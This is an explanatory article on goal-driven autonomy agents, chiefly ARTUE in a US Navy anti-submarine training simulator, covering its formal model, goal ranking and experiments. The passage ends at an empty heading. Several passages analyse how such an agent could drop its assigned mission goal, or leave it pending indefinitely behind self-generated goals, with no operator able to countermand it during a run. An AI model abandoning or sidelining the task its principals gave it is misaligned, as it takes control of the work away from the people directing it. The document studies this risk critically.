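# Goal-driven autonomy agents in naval tactical simulations

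## The goal-driven autonomy model and the Navy simulator

Goal-driven autonomy (GDA) is a design for software agents that can change their goals while they act. The agent predicts the result of each step in its plan and compares the prediction with what it observes. If the two differ, it looks for a cause and may then adopt a new goal. Goal reasoning is the wider ability to form, rank, change and drop one's own goals while acting. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, presented the GDA model and an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). They tested ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that the US Navy uses to train officers in anti-submarine warfare. Matthew Molineaux worked at Knexus Research Corporation, a company in Virginia, and Matthew Klenk and David Aha worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL).

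Someone gives the agent a mission goal before a run starts. During the run, the agent may add self-generated goals in response to what it observes. Subordination means that self-generated goals serve the mission goal, or give way to it when the two conflict. Whether an agent meets this condition depends on both the general model and what its designers put into the agent.

### The tactical action officer and the TAO Sandbox

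On a US Navy cruiser, destroyer or frigate, the tactical action officer (TAO) runs the watch team in the ship's command center. A Navy lesson text, *Division Officer Training*, describes the TAO as the commanding officer's representative in the tactical use of weapons and the defense of the ship. Much of the job is supervision, according to *Designing and Implementing Intelligent Tutoring Instruction for Tactical Action Officers* (2007), by Stottler, Davis and colleagues. Members of the watch team decide for themselves what their duties require and announce it before they act. The TAO acknowledges correct decisions, countermands wrong ones, and orders any action the team overlooks. Under this arrangement, which the Navy calls "command by negation," subordinates have a good deal of initiative, but a superior can always cancel their decisions.

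Officers learn the role in three months of classroom and simulator time at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island. Allen Munro and Quentin Pizzini of the University of Southern California developed the TAO Sandbox for the school, with funding from the Office of Naval Research and steady advice from the school's instructors. *Learning Anti-Submarine Warfare with a Game-Like Tactical Planner* (Munro, Pizzini and Bewley, 2009) uses the name "ASW Sandbox", for anti-submarine warfare, and reserves "TAO Sandbox" for a planned extension to surface warfare and air defense. The developers had an earlier tool that checked where students placed ships on a static map, but they judged that approach too limited for hunting submarines. Students needed scenarios that played out over time, because an officer hunting submarines has to keep responding to the opponent's moves and to the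 way sound travels in the water.

The school has used the simulator in its course for future department heads since 2008. To build a scenario, an instructor chooses a map, positions the units on both sides, and sets the environmental conditions that determine sonar, radar and visual range. The instructor also writes a mission briefing, which typically gives the commander's intent and any intelligence about hostile units. Students then run the scenario, usually much faster than real time. They command ships, planes and helicopters, and search with the ships' sonars and with sonobuoys, which are floating sonar devices. Helicopters can lower a sonar into the water or drop torpedoes. The program records every action, so a class can replay and discuss a group's solution.

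Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues (2009), in *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox*, list three typical objectives:

- locate and engage enemy submarines;
- identify all the ships in an area in order to find a particular one;
- escort an essential vessel to a destination such as a naval base.

The player does not know where the submarines are or which of the other ships are hostile. The computer-controlled units tend to follow preset paths until one of the player's ships comes within range, and then they may fire a torpedo. The difficulty therefore comes mostly from what the player cannot see, and much less from an enemy that adapts. This is a reasonable starting point for research on surprise, but doing well against these opponents does not show that an agent could cope with cunning ones.

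### Why researchers wanted goals that could change

Most research on planning treats the goal as fixed. The planner receives a starting state, a goal and a set of available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. In *Hierarchical Goal Networks and Goal-Driven Autonomy*, Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues (2013) point out that this approach fits poorly with environments in which outside events often force an agent to postpone or abandon its current goals for more urgent ones.

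A designer could try to avoid the problem by writing down the right goal for every situation in advance. In *Goal Reasoning*, a magazine article looking back on the NRL group's work, Aha (2018) expresses this as a function $F_g : S \to G$ from situations to goals. If the function is complete, the agent only has to look up its goal. Goal reasoning becomes useful when nobody can feasibly write the complete function and a human operator is not always there to give new orders. Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013) made a similar argument in the preface to the workshop volume *Goal Reasoning*, and added that no mature application yet existed. In the Sandbox, the researchers stipulate that there is no operator, although a real destroyer has a full watch team. This assumption is more natural for an underwater vehicle, which may be out of contact for weeks.

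The immediate forerunner was Michael Cox's agent INTRO. Aha credits it with directly inspiring the NRL research, and Auslander and colleagues had already cited *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents* (Cox, 2007) as one of the few exceptions to the rule that planners take their goals as given. An earlier symposium paper with the same title (Cox, 2005) works through an example. INTRO operates in a version of the Wumpus World, a textbook game in which an agent looks for gold in a cave inhabited by a monster, the wumpus. Here the cave is a corridor of four cells, and the wumpus is harmless but screams when it is hungry. INTRO's story-understanding component passes over a few uneventful moves, then identifies the scream as something to explain. It retrieves from memory a pattern in which hunger causes screaming. INTRO then forms the goal of removing the hunger, its planner produces a plan to feed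 the wumpus, and the screaming stops.

Cox called the example extremely simple and rather contrived. He had also hard-coded an important choice, so INTRO always responded to an anomaly by trying to change the world, never by revising its idea of what screaming means. INTRO still has most of GDA, since it goes from an anomaly to an explanation, a new goal and a new plan. But it doesn't test whether the new goal matters to the task at hand. Its rule is to remove the cause of the anomaly, regardless of the gold.

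### Putting an agent in the trainee's place

Munro and Pizzini designed the Sandbox for a human player, with little support for automated players. Auslander and colleagues wrote an interface that let a program issue the same orders as a trainee and read the simulation's state. They connected it to the Lightweight Integration and Evaluation Testbed (LIET), a free Knexus tool for linking simulators to agents. LIET starts the simulator, translates its state into the planner's notation, and converts the plan into orders the simulator can execute.

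The first agent the NRL team installed was a modified version of SHOP2, a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner. An HTN planner uses methods that people wrote in advance to break a task into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. For example, a method for identifying a ship might split the job into choosing a free helicopter, working out where to intercept the ship, and flying there. The team modified SHOP2 to reason about time because the simulated world keeps changing while the plan runs.

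Good methods make an HTN planner much faster in complicated domains, because it considers only approaches that an expert has already thought of. But this makes the planner depend heavily on the expert. Shivashankar and colleagues note that one missing or faulty method can leave it unable to find a valid plan. The organizers of the 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, the forerunner of SHOP2, because its developers had written the HTN version of one test domain incorrectly. This dependence also matters for subordination, because an agent that relies on an HTN planner can act only on goals for which somebody has supplied methods. That makes the agent less flexible, but also limits how far it can stray from what its designers had in mind.

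The 2009 work produced a working connection to the simulator but no experiment, and the researchers left systematic evaluation for later. The interface covered every action required in version 1.11 of the simulator but did not fully support units added in newer versions, such as air bases and missile launchers.

### A surprise that needs only a new plan

Auslander and colleagues described a helicopter sent to identify a ship as an example of what they wanted an agent to handle. The helicopter must come within visual range to identify the ship. The planner has only the ship's present speed and bearing, so it routes the helicopter as if the ship will hold its course. Soon afterwards the ship turns 180 degrees. The helicopter flies its route, never gets close enough to see the ship, and completes the plan without identifying it.

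They offered this as a simple scenario that requires "dynamic goal reasoning and management", but it is not clear that it does. The agent's goal is still to identify the ship, the helicopter can still do it, and a new route based on the new course would repair the failure. They came close to granting this when they wrote that either dynamic reasoning or re-planning would fix the situation. Making a new plan for the same goal after the old one fails is replanning, which an agent can do without being able to choose goals.

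The explanation for the ship's turn could make the episode a case for goal reasoning. In the scenario, the ship turns to avoid identification. An agent that concludes only that the ship changed course needs a new route, but if it concludes that the ship is evading it, it might have grounds to treat the ship as hostile. A different goal, such as protecting its own vessels, could then become more urgent than identification.

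The same report lists other surprises that give the agent more reason to reconsider its goal: a torpedo destroys one of its ships during a search, a hostile vessel turns up during an identification task, or someone reports a submarine sighting. If the sighting comes during an escort mission, the agent might generate the goal "engage the submarine." That goal could serve the mission by protecting the vessel under escort, or compete with it by drawing the escorts away and leaving that vessel exposed.

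### The formal model

Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, give a compact statement of GDA. It extends an existing model of online planning, by the computer scientist Dana Nau, in which a planner makes plans and a controller carries them out. They represent the environment as a tuple

$$\Sigma = (S, A, F, \gamma), \qquad \gamma : S \times (A \cup F) \to 2^S.$$

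Here $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $F$ is the set of exogenous events, which the agent doesn't cause, such as a storm or another ship's turn. The transition function $\gamma$ takes a state and an action or event and returns the set of states that could follow. This set is an element of $2^S$, the set of all subsets of $S$, so one action may have several possible outcomes. In a complex environment, the agent has only partial access to this information, so it uses a model of the environment, $M_\Sigma$, which may be incomplete or wrong.

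The planner receives $M_\Sigma$, the current state $s_c$ and a current goal $g_c$. A goal is a condition that some states in $S$ satisfy. The planner returns a sequence of actions $[a_c, \dots, a_{c+n}]$ and a sequence of expectations $[x_c, \dots, x_{c+n}]$. Each expectation is a set of constraints on the state that should result from the corresponding action. For instance, after the agent carries out $a_c$, the new state $s_{c+1}$ should satisfy $x_c$.

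The controller begins with an initial state $s_0$, an initial goal $g_0$ and the model $M_\Sigma$. The initial goal is the mission goal. The controller passes all three to the planner, sends the resulting actions to the environment one by one, and performs four tasks as observations come back:

1. Discrepancy detection compares the observed state with the expectation. If the observation violates any of the constraints, the difference is a discrepancy $d$.
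2. Explanation generation hypothesizes a cause $e$ for the discrepancy.
3. Goal formation produces a goal $g$ in response, given $d$, $e$ and the current state. In the version of Shivashankar and colleagues this step may also produce several goals, or none.
4. Goal management updates the set of pending goals $G_P$, those the agent has accepted and has not yet achieved or dropped, and selects one of them for the planner.

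In the helicopter example, the plan's last expectation is that the agent has identified the ship. The discrepancy is that the observed state violates this expectation, and the explanation is the change of course. Goal formation produces no new goal, so the planner receives the old goal with the new state.

GDA doesn't specify an algorithm for any of the four tasks and treats the planner as a black box, so both very simple and very sophisticated programs can be instances of it. ARTUE's rules for forming and ranking goals are one way to implement the last two tasks.

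### What the model leaves open

Powell and colleagues define goal management permissively, writing that the step may work "by adding g or deleting/modifying other pending goals". The mission goal comes in as $g_0$, but after that it has the same status in the notation as any goal the agent forms later. In Aha's later restatement, the set of pending goals starts out empty even though the operator has already supplied a goal, so an implementer has to decide whether the mission goal belongs to the set. An agent could delete its mission goal at the first sign of a storm, spend the rest of the run in harbor, and still satisfy the definition of GDA.

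One decent reason for this is that missions can become impossible. An agent that could never drop the goal "escort the vessel to base" would be stuck with a pointless task if a torpedo sank the vessel. But the model treats this case the same way as one in which the mission is still achievable and another goal outranks it. Aha acknowledges related gaps in GDA, which does not explicitly represent constraints on goals or a process for suspending or revising goals when their plans cannot be executed.

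The form of the mission goal adds to the difficulty. A student in the Sandbox reads a briefing that includes the commander's intent, and can use it to judge whether the commander would want them to chase a submarine. The agent receives a condition to bring about without the reasons for it, so any judgment about what serves the mission must come from other parts of the design, such as the goal rules, the ranking or the planner's methods.

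The research program did not set out to measure subordination. The hypothesis in a later article on ARTUE, *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (2012), was that GDA lets an agent respond more effectively to unexpected events. A good score for effectiveness is compatible with several different relations between the mission goal and the rest, so it helps to put the same four questions to each agent:

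- Who decides which goals the agent can form? If experts write every rule, the agent can surprise them only through combinations of circumstances that they failed to foresee. If the agent learns its rules or derives goals from general motives, the range is wider and harder to inspect beforehand.
- Who ranks the goals? An agent may have only harmless goals on its list and still neglect its mission because it gives one of them too much weight. The ranking may consist of fixed numbers from an expert, or the agent may calculate it during the run.
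- Does the agent return to the mission afterwards? A detour to shelter from a storm is compatible with an escort mission if the escort resumes when the weather clears. For that to happen the mission goal has to stay among the pending goals during the detour, or something has to put it back.
- Can the agent drop the mission goal? If it can, it matters what triggers the decision: proof that the mission has become impossible, an estimate that it costs too much, or just a higher number attached to something else. If it cannot, the designers need some other way to deal with a mission that no longer makes sense.

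## How ARTUE forms and ranks its goals

ARTUE implements the four steps of the GDA model. It plans with a modified version of SHOP2, detects discrepancies by comparing two sets of facts, and explains them with a truth maintenance system, a program that records which conclusions depend on which assumptions. It forms and ranks goals using rules written by human experts, which Powell and colleagues call principles. Each principle specifies a situation, a goal to form when that situation arises, and the goal's importance.

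All of these components work on the same kind of data. A state of the world is a set of literals, which are short logical statements such as `(storm-signs)` or `(at-x helicopter1 35)`. Goals take the same form, so `(sheltered ship1)` is the goal of having ship1 in shelter. In a later version of ARTUE, the record of a single decision in the TAO Sandbox contained 40 to 70 literals. Powell and colleagues estimate that one to five of these are usually enough to determine whether a given goal applies. Much of the work in building ARTUE is therefore specifying which few literals matter.

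### A planner that projects the world forward

SHOP2 plans steps in the order the agent will carry them out, so at every point in its search it has a prediction of the state that the earlier steps will produce. ARTUE can use these predictions as the agent's expectations and doesn't need a separate program to generate them.

Because the Sandbox keeps changing while a plan runs, the planner also has to predict movements that the agent doesn't control. *Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) extends an HTN planner to handle quantities that change continuously, including nonlinearly. While a ship holds its speed and heading, its position changes linearly. If it accelerates at a constant rate $a$ from an initial speed $v_0$, the distance it covers in time $t$ is $v_0t + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, which is nonlinear. A "wait" action makes the planner calculate these changes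 from a given state. The planner can then send a helicopter to a point, have it wait there, and predict where the other vessels will be when the wait ends.

These calculations make planning slower. The researchers compared their planner with one that handles only linear change and with an HTN planner that handles only discrete change, and found that domain knowledge largely offset the slowdown. Much of that knowledge is in the planner's methods, so the planner depends on an expert's work to make better predictions without taking much longer.

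According to *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023), a critique of the architecture by two computer scientists at the University of New Hampshire, ARTUE's planner also tries to anticipate exogenous events. This affects the agent's goals as well as its plans, because in the GDA model a goal forms in response to a failed expectation. If the planner correctly predicts that a storm will overtake the ship at noon, the storm matches the expectation and triggers no new goal. The agent has to deal with the storm within the plan for its current goal, using whatever methods the planner has for bad weather. Better prediction thus gives the agent fewer occasions to generate its own goals. The model also has no separate safeguard against a danger that the planner foresees but has no method for avoiding.

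### From a mismatch to a hidden cause

Powell and colleagues report that ARTUE detects discrepancies by set difference. Let $x$ be the set of observable literals that the planner predicted for the present moment, and $o$ the set that the agent observes. Then

$$x \setminus o \qquad \text{and} \qquad o \setminus x$$

contain, respectively, the facts that the agent expected but did not find and the facts that it found but did not expect. If both sets are empty, the plan is on course. Otherwise there is a discrepancy.

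The test is simple, but it relies heavily on the planner's accuracy. A small error in a predicted position would make two literals differ, so a planner with poor projections could cause a false alarm at almost every step. The test also doesn't account for the mission or measure the importance of a difference, so it treats a sunken ship and a helicopter that arrives slightly late alike. A later component has to judge whether a surprise matters.

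To explain a discrepancy, ARTUE uses an assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS), which the computer scientist Johan de Kleer introduced in 1986. An ATMS starts with assumptions that might be true and rules for what follows from them. For each statement, it keeps a list of the smallest sets of assumptions that would make the statement true. When a set leads to a contradiction, the ATMS marks it as a "nogood" and removes it from every list. A program can therefore consider several rival explanations at once, without committing to one and starting over if it is wrong.

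In ARTUE, the assumptions concern facts that the agent can't observe directly, such as the position of a submerged submarine. If $K$ is everything the agent already has on record, including its model of how the world works, and $d$ is the surprising observation, then an explanation is a smallest set of assumptions $A$ such that

$$K \cup A \models d \qquad \text{and} \qquad K \cup A \not\models \bot.$$

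The first condition requires that $d$ follow from the assumptions together with the record, and the second requires that the assumptions not contradict the record. Philosophers call this abduction, which means inferring a possible explanation from an observation.

Abduction of this kind has two limits that affect the goals ARTUE can form. First, an ATMS can combine only the assumptions it has, so if the model leaves out mines, no explanation will include one. Second, several explanations may pass the consistency test. An ATMS cannot choose between them on its own, so an agent needs a further rule or a guess. If the agent chooses the wrong explanation, it may form a goal that fits that explanation but not the real situation, such as responding to a submarine that isn't there.

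### Principles and intensities

A principle can be written as a triple $p = (\varphi, g, i)$, where $\varphi$ is a condition on the situation, $g$ is a goal, and $i$ is a number called the goal's intensity. When the state and the explanation together satisfy $\varphi$, the principle fires and ARTUE forms the goal $g$ with intensity $i$. The condition may contain variables, so one principle about hostile submarines can cover every one the agent meets.

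The goal manager adds the new goal to the pending goals and decides which of them the planner should work on. McKenney and Ruml describe it as ranking goals by their "hard-coded intensity levels". If $G_P$ is the set of pending goals and $i(g)$ is the intensity of goal $g$, the simplest rule of this kind selects

$$g' = \arg\max_{g \in G_P} i(g),$$

the pending goal with the highest number. For the mission goal to take part in this comparison, someone has to give it an intensity too.

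The planner receives one goal at a time. *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017), an earlier critique from the same university, describes a goal reasoner that takes the agent's present goal, the state and a model of the environment, then either keeps that goal or replaces it. The output doesn't include the reason for a change. If the goal reasoner replaces "bring the harvester home" with "deploy defenses", the planner has no information that the defenses were for the harvester.

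This separation was deliberate. Powell and colleagues contrast ARTUE with architectures such as Soar, a long-running project to build a general model of the mind. In these architectures, an agent gets its goals by repeatedly breaking down a few top-level ones, so every goal can be traced back to a top-level goal. If the mission is the only top-level goal, everything the agent does is at least an attempt to serve it. Powell and colleagues consider this approach restrictive. They argue that an agent should perform more robustly in a changing environment if it represents the relative importance of each goal and manages its pending goals explicitly. An agent on a cargo run, for example, would not arrive at the goal of rescuing another ship's crew by breaking down "deliver the cargo". ARTUE can form that goal because its goals need no connection to the mission, but this also means it has no chain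 of goals leading back to the mission that someone could check.

### A torpedo strike, step by step

In one of the scenarios Molineaux and colleagues used to test ARTUE, the agent starts with the goal of identifying nearby ships, but then a submarine attacks. The trace below follows that outline, though all its literals, names and numbers are illustrative.

ARTUE commands two ships, ship1 and ship2, and a helicopter. Its mission goal, which has intensity 5, is to identify three unknown vessels, contact1 to contact3. The helicopter has identified the first two as merchant ships and is flying toward contact3, which is 40 miles away. ship1 and ship2 are following at a distance.

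**The expectation.** For the end of the current flight leg, the planner has predicted a state that includes these literals:

`(afloat ship1)`, `(afloat ship2)`, `(at helicopter1 sector4)`

There is no submarine in the agent's record, so the prediction contains no attack.

**The discrepancy.** A torpedo sinks ship2. The agent now observes:

`(afloat ship1)`, `(torpedo-hit ship2)`, `(at helicopter1 sector4)`

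The set difference contains `(afloat ship2)`, which the agent expected but did not find, and `(torpedo-hit ship2)`, which it found unexpectedly. The helicopter is where the agent expected, so it is not included.

**The explanation.** According to the agent's model, a torpedo hit requires a hostile vessel with torpedoes within range of the target. Three assumptions would each supply one:

- $a_1$: a hidden submarine is within range of ship2;
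- $a_2$: contact2 is hostile and armed;
- $a_3$: contact3 is hostile and armed, and is within range of ship2.

The ATMS starts with the list $\{\{a_1\}, \{a_2\}, \{a_3\}\}$ for the statement `(torpedo-hit ship2)`. But the helicopter has already identified contact2 as a merchant ship, which contradicts $a_2$, and contact3 is much too far away for $a_3$, so $\{a_2\}$ and $\{a_3\}$ become nogoods. Only $\{a_1\}$ is left, so the agent adds sub1, a submarine it has never observed, to its record.

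An expert has written a principle that tells ARTUE to form the goal of destroying a hostile submarine, with intensity 8, if the submarine is within range of one of the agent's ships. If ship1 is close enough to ship2's last position to satisfy this condition, ARTUE substitutes sub1 for the variable in the principle and forms the goal `(destroyed sub1)`.

The goal manager now has two pending goals, `(destroyed sub1)` at 8 and the mission goal at 5. It selects the goal with the higher number, `(destroyed sub1)`, and sends it to the planner.

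The planner looks up the task that corresponds to this goal and uses its methods to break the task down. The resulting plan recalls the helicopter, sends it to lower its sonar near where ship2 sank, and has it drop a torpedo once it has found the submarine. The plan comes with new expectations, including a sonar contact after the search. If the sonar finds nothing, that is another discrepancy, and the cycle starts again.

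The helicopter turned back a few minutes before it would have come within sight of contact3. ARTUE had found a mismatch, inferred a submarine, matched a rule and compared the two goals' priorities, 8 and 5. It didn't reason about whether the new goal served the mission. Most officers would probably still approve, since a submarine that has sunk one ship could sink the other, and ARTUE needs a ship and a working helicopter to identify anything.

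Suppose instead that ship1 could have left the area at full speed, and that the commander urgently needed to identify contact3 because a convoy was about to pass it. If ship1 is still within range of the submarine at the moment of the strike, the discrepancy, the explanation, the principle and the two intensities all stay the same. ARTUE would still recall the helicopter, and the convoy would pass contact3 without knowing what it was. ARTUE therefore makes a good decision in the original version because the expert guessed, before the run, that hunting a nearby submarine usually matters more than identifying ships.

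### Whether the agent returns to its mission

Once the submarine is gone, the agent ought to go back to contact3. What it does depends on what the goal manager did with the mission goal when it sent the planner after the submarine, as the same illustrative numbers show:

| Moment | Pending goals | Goal sent to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | identify contacts (5) | identify contacts |
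| After the strike, if the manager keeps the mission goal | destroy sub1 (8), identify contacts (5) | destroy sub1 |
| After the submarine sinks | identify contacts (5) | identify contacts |
| After the strike, if the manager deletes the mission goal | destroy sub1 (8) | destroy sub1 |
| After the submarine sinks | none | none |

If the mission goal stays on the list, it becomes the highest-ranked goal again without any further rule. The agent still needs a signal that the hunt is over, because a successful torpedo attack matches the plan's prediction and so produces no discrepancy. Paredes and Ruml list monitoring goal achievement among the goal reasoner's duties, which could provide this signal. If the manager has deleted the mission goal, the agent will resume the mission only if a principle forms the goal again.

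The evidence suggests that ARTUE resumes its original mission after an interruption, but does not settle how. McKenney and Ruml write that the submarine attack "adds" a goal in the scouting scenario, and that a storm and a sinking ship add goals in another, which suggests that the original goal remains. Powell and colleagues used ARTUE, with its expert-written principles, as the standard of good performance in a scenario where a ship has to rescue a foundered vessel and then head for port, which suggests that it did go on to port after the rescue. The version of ARTUE that learned its own rules at first failed to make this transition, and did not recognize that it had completed the rescue. ARTUE therefore returns to its mission only if its designers or its training provide for it.

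A simulated driver from the same period arranges its goals more explicitly. *Goal Substitution in Response to Surprises* (Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent that drives a car through a grid of city streets. Its primary goal is to follow its route, and its background goals concern safety. When the car loses traction on ice in the middle of a turn, an ordinary controller turns the wheel further and crashes into a building. The agent instead suspends the route goal and brings the safety goals forward, steering in the direction of the skid and braking until it regains control. It then returns the safety goals to the background and resumes the route goal, computing a new route to the destination because it has missed the turn.

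Bobrow and colleagues considered their architecture very similar to ARTUE's, but it subordinates goals differently. The driver suspends its primary goal during an emergency and resumes it when traction returns, so the agent never has to rank that goal against others before resuming it. They concede that their model of foreground and background goals is very simple. With two kinds of goal and one kind of emergency, it avoids most of the conflicts that a ship in the Sandbox could face.

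### Where people have authority over ARTUE

Every goal ARTUE adds during a run is an instance of a pattern in a principle that an expert wrote beforehand, so the agent cannot invent new kinds of goals. The list of principles therefore shows what ARTUE might try to do. The agent determines when to add a goal and fills in the particulars, such as which submarine to attack.

The planner also limits which goals can affect the agent's behavior. Powell and colleagues assume that every goal has a corresponding SHOP2 task that achieves it, so a principle that proposed a goal without one would have no effect. An expert could also use the planner's methods to protect the mission, for instance by writing a submarine-hunting method that always leaves one aircraft free for other work. That aircraft would have no orders while the agent was planning only for the hunt, unless the method also included orders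 for it.

People also supply ARTUE's model of the environment and the assumptions it can make. The model determines which events the planner predicts, and therefore which ones are unexpected. The assumptions determine which hidden causes ARTUE considers when explaining an unexpected event. An error in either can lead to the wrong goal even if every principle is sound. In the torpedo trace, if the model overstated a torpedo's range, ARTUE might not rule out contact3 and could end up hunting a merchant ship.

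Missing principles endanger the mission less than mistaken ones. Powell and colleagues point out that ARTUE can't respond properly to a novel situation, one for which nobody has encoded what goal to select and how to rank it. If no principle matches a surprise, ARTUE forms no new goal, so the old goal remains the only candidate. The agent may then do badly, perhaps by sailing on when it should have taken cover, but it does not abandon its assigned task. The designers of T-ARTUE, a version that learns, saw this limit as a lack of autonomy and set out to remove it.

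Only people who act before the run have this authority. A tactical action officer can countermand a subordinate's decision on the spot, but nobody in the experimental setup could cancel ARTUE's decision to hunt the submarine. The expert has to anticipate every objection a commander might raise and express it using only conditions and numbers.

### What a fixed intensity cannot express

A goal's intensity represents its importance, but the right choice between two goals also depends on each goal's cost and chance of success. Destroying a submarine might take ten minutes or the rest of the day, and the last unidentified ship might be at anchor or about to sail out of reach. McKenney and Ruml raise this objection to a "hand-tuned goal prioritization scheme" and argue that only a planner can properly estimate the cost of each possible outcome in the current context. ARTUE's planner could supply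 some of these estimates, but ARTUE ranks its goals before running the planner.

An expert who sets intensities for ten goals also fixes the priority in all 45 possible pairs. The expert will never have thought about some of these pairs, such as rescuing survivors and clearing a mine. Each priority then applies whenever both goals are pending.

If the mission had the highest intensity, no self-generated goal could displace it, including the goal of sheltering from a storm that would sink the ship and end the mission. ARTUE would then behave much like an agent that can only replan. A lower intensity lets ARTUE take shelter, but it also lets every other goal with a higher intensity interrupt the mission, whether or not that goal helps the mission. A single scale can't express the rule "hunt the submarine if it endangers the identification task, and otherwise leave it alone", because that rule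 depends on the relation between two goals, while each intensity is assigned to a single goal.

Fixed intensities do not limit the number of interruptions either. If a second submarine appears as soon as the first is gone, the same principle fires again with the same intensity. The mission goal's intensity doesn't rise as its deadline approaches or as delays add up. The agent could therefore leave a mission goal pending for an entire run and never work on it again, without formally dropping it.

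An agent should sometimes interrupt its mission for a goal that does not advance the mission. Powell and colleagues give the example of an agent that is carrying cargo when a nearby ship asks for assistance. The agent continues its delivery, and the expert marks this as a mistake because the correct goal was to render aid. A principle with a high intensity is a reasonable way to make an agent put some duties before its orders. But ARTUE represents a duty to rescue sailors, a precaution that protects the mission, and a distraction from the mission in the same way, as a goal with a number.

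An expert could work around this by writing more specific conditions. One principle might give the submarine hunt an intensity of 8 when the submarine blocks the way to an unidentified ship, and another might give it 3 when the ships can safely leave the area. The ranking would then take account of the mission, provided that the state description contained the relevant facts. But the expert would need a separate principle for each relevant combination of threat and mission. As the expert covered more combinations, the principles would come closer to a complete table of goals for every situation, which the researchers had hoped to avoid writing.

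## What ARTUE's experiments showed

ARTUE's developers published two sets of experiments. In 2010, Molineaux and colleagues ran the agent on three scenarios in the TAO Sandbox and found that it performed well and that each of its components contributed to the result. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations*, Klenk, Molineaux and Aha then added a second simulator, the strategy game Battle of Survival, and compared ARTUE with two agents that kept their starting goals throughout. ARTUE outperformed both.

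ARTUE's experiments are good evidence that an agent can benefit from forming its own goals, but weaker evidence that those goals will stay subordinate to a mission, because of how the researchers defined success and which surprises they chose.

### Scouting, Iceberg and SubHunt

In Scouting, ARTUE starts with the goal of identifying nearby ships. A hidden submarine then attacks, and the agent adds the goal of identifying and destroying it. The agent can detect the submarine only with its sensors, so it has to spend time searching before it can attack. McKenney and Ruml note that the agent earns a reward for destroying the submarine. The starting goal doesn't include this task.

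In the Iceberg scenario, the agent starts by carrying cargo between points on the map. Then lightning strikes an iceberg, a severe storm develops and a nearby ship starts to sink. ARTUE responds by adding the goals of taking shelter and rescuing the people on the ship. Powell and colleagues, who used Iceberg again in 2011, describe the iceberg as forming during the scenario. Researchers call an environment like this "open" because objects can appear that the agent had no record of when it made its plan.

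Of the two new goals in Iceberg, the rescue only delays the cargo delivery, while sheltering protects the ship carrying the cargo. A planner with information about the storm could therefore include a stop in harbor as a step in the delivery.

In SubHunt, the mission is to find and destroy a submarine, so the agent expects an enemy from the start. The submarine lays mines, which the agent also has to sweep, and Powell and colleagues mention a nearby ship in distress. It isn't clear whether sweeping is part of the mission. McKenney and Ruml include it in their description of the goal, while Powell and colleagues list mines among the developments an agent must learn to respond to. If sweeping is part of the mission, an agent that ignored the mines to chase the submarine would fail part of its mission. If ARTUE adds the goal itself, sweeping takes time from the hunt, and someone has to decide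 when that is worthwhile. Clearing a mine in the ship's path helps the hunt, because a ship that hits a mine may be unable to continue the chase, but clearing one the ship has already passed mostly helps other vessels.

### Removing parts of the agent

Molineaux and colleagues concluded from their evaluation that each component of ARTUE "is necessary and contributes to the performance of the integrated system". Researchers usually support such a claim with an ablation study, in which they disable one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. McKenney and Ruml report that ARTUE performed worse without its goal reasoning component, but they object that this cannot show that every other design would need one.

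The contribution of any single ARTUE component is hard to isolate because each depends on the one before it. Without discrepancy detection, the later components would have no input, and the agent would carry out its first plan. The resulting drop in performance would reflect the loss of all these components, not just the detector.

In Scouting, the result of removing goal formation is nearly certain in advance. ARTUE's starting goal is only to identify ships, so without goal formation it can't adopt the goal of destroying the submarine or aim for the submarine reward, however well it scouts.

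In *DiscoverHistory* (2012), Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk studied the effect of explanation more directly. Their agent, DHAgent, operates in environments that it can only partly observe, where exogenous events are deterministic, meaning that the same conditions always lead to the same event. An unexpected event is therefore a clue to conditions the agent couldn't see. DHAgent infers what those conditions may have been, adds them to its knowledge and uses them to make better projections when it plans. In an ablation study, generating explanations significantly increased the agent's achievement of its goals.

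An agent can benefit from explanation in this way without changing its goal. In Scouting, an agent that inferred that a submarine was present could send its ships around the area and keep identifying contacts. Some of ARTUE's advantage may come from better beliefs like this one. If so, a designer could get that part of the advantage without giving the agent any power over its goals, and the problem of subordination would not arise.

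### Three scenarios in a strategy game

Battle of Survival, later known as Bos Wars, is an open-source real-time strategy game that Paredes and Ruml compare to StarCraft. The agent directs units such as harvesters, which collect titanium and other resources, and it can see only part of what is on the map. It pursues goals, such as bringing a harvester back to base, through smaller actions, such as moving the harvester one step.

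**Resource Gathering.** The agent knows where some resources are, but there may be a more convenient titanium deposit that it hasn't found yet. Suppose it is sending a harvester to a deposit 12 steps from the base, and on the way it discovers another only 5 steps from the base. A round trip takes 24 steps to the old deposit and 10 to the new one, so an agent that switches can deliver more than twice as many loads in a long game.

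Whether the switch is a change of goal depends on how the designer worded the goal. An agent told to "harvest the deposit at this location" needs a new goal, while one told to "bring titanium to the base" needs only a better plan. A designer who gives an agent narrow goals will therefore see more goal reasoning than one who gives it broad goals, even when both agents make the same moves.

In the Escort scenario, the agent doesn't know where the enemy units are until one attacks, and by then it is too late to deploy defenses. This is a problem for the GDA model, in which the agent forms a goal after an expectation fails. If the attack is the first sign of trouble, ARTUE learns about the enemy no sooner than an agent that only replans. To do better, it has to infer the enemy's presence from an earlier clue or treat the first attack as a reason to defend later journeys. In both cases, the new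 goal of deploying defenses clearly serves the original goal.

In the Exploration scenario, some paths turn out to be impassable, which can make some of the agent's goals unachievable. Here the agent should be willing to drop a goal. This is the strongest case for letting an agent abandon an assigned task, and a fairly safe one, because the goal really is out of reach and persisting cannot accomplish anything. In other scenarios, an agent may find it harder to tell whether a goal is achievable. ARTUE's HTN planner can fail to find a plan because the goal is impossible, but also because an expert forgot to write a method. An agent that dropped its goal whenever the planner failed would sometimes give up on a mission it could have completed.

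### Planning once, replanning and changing goals

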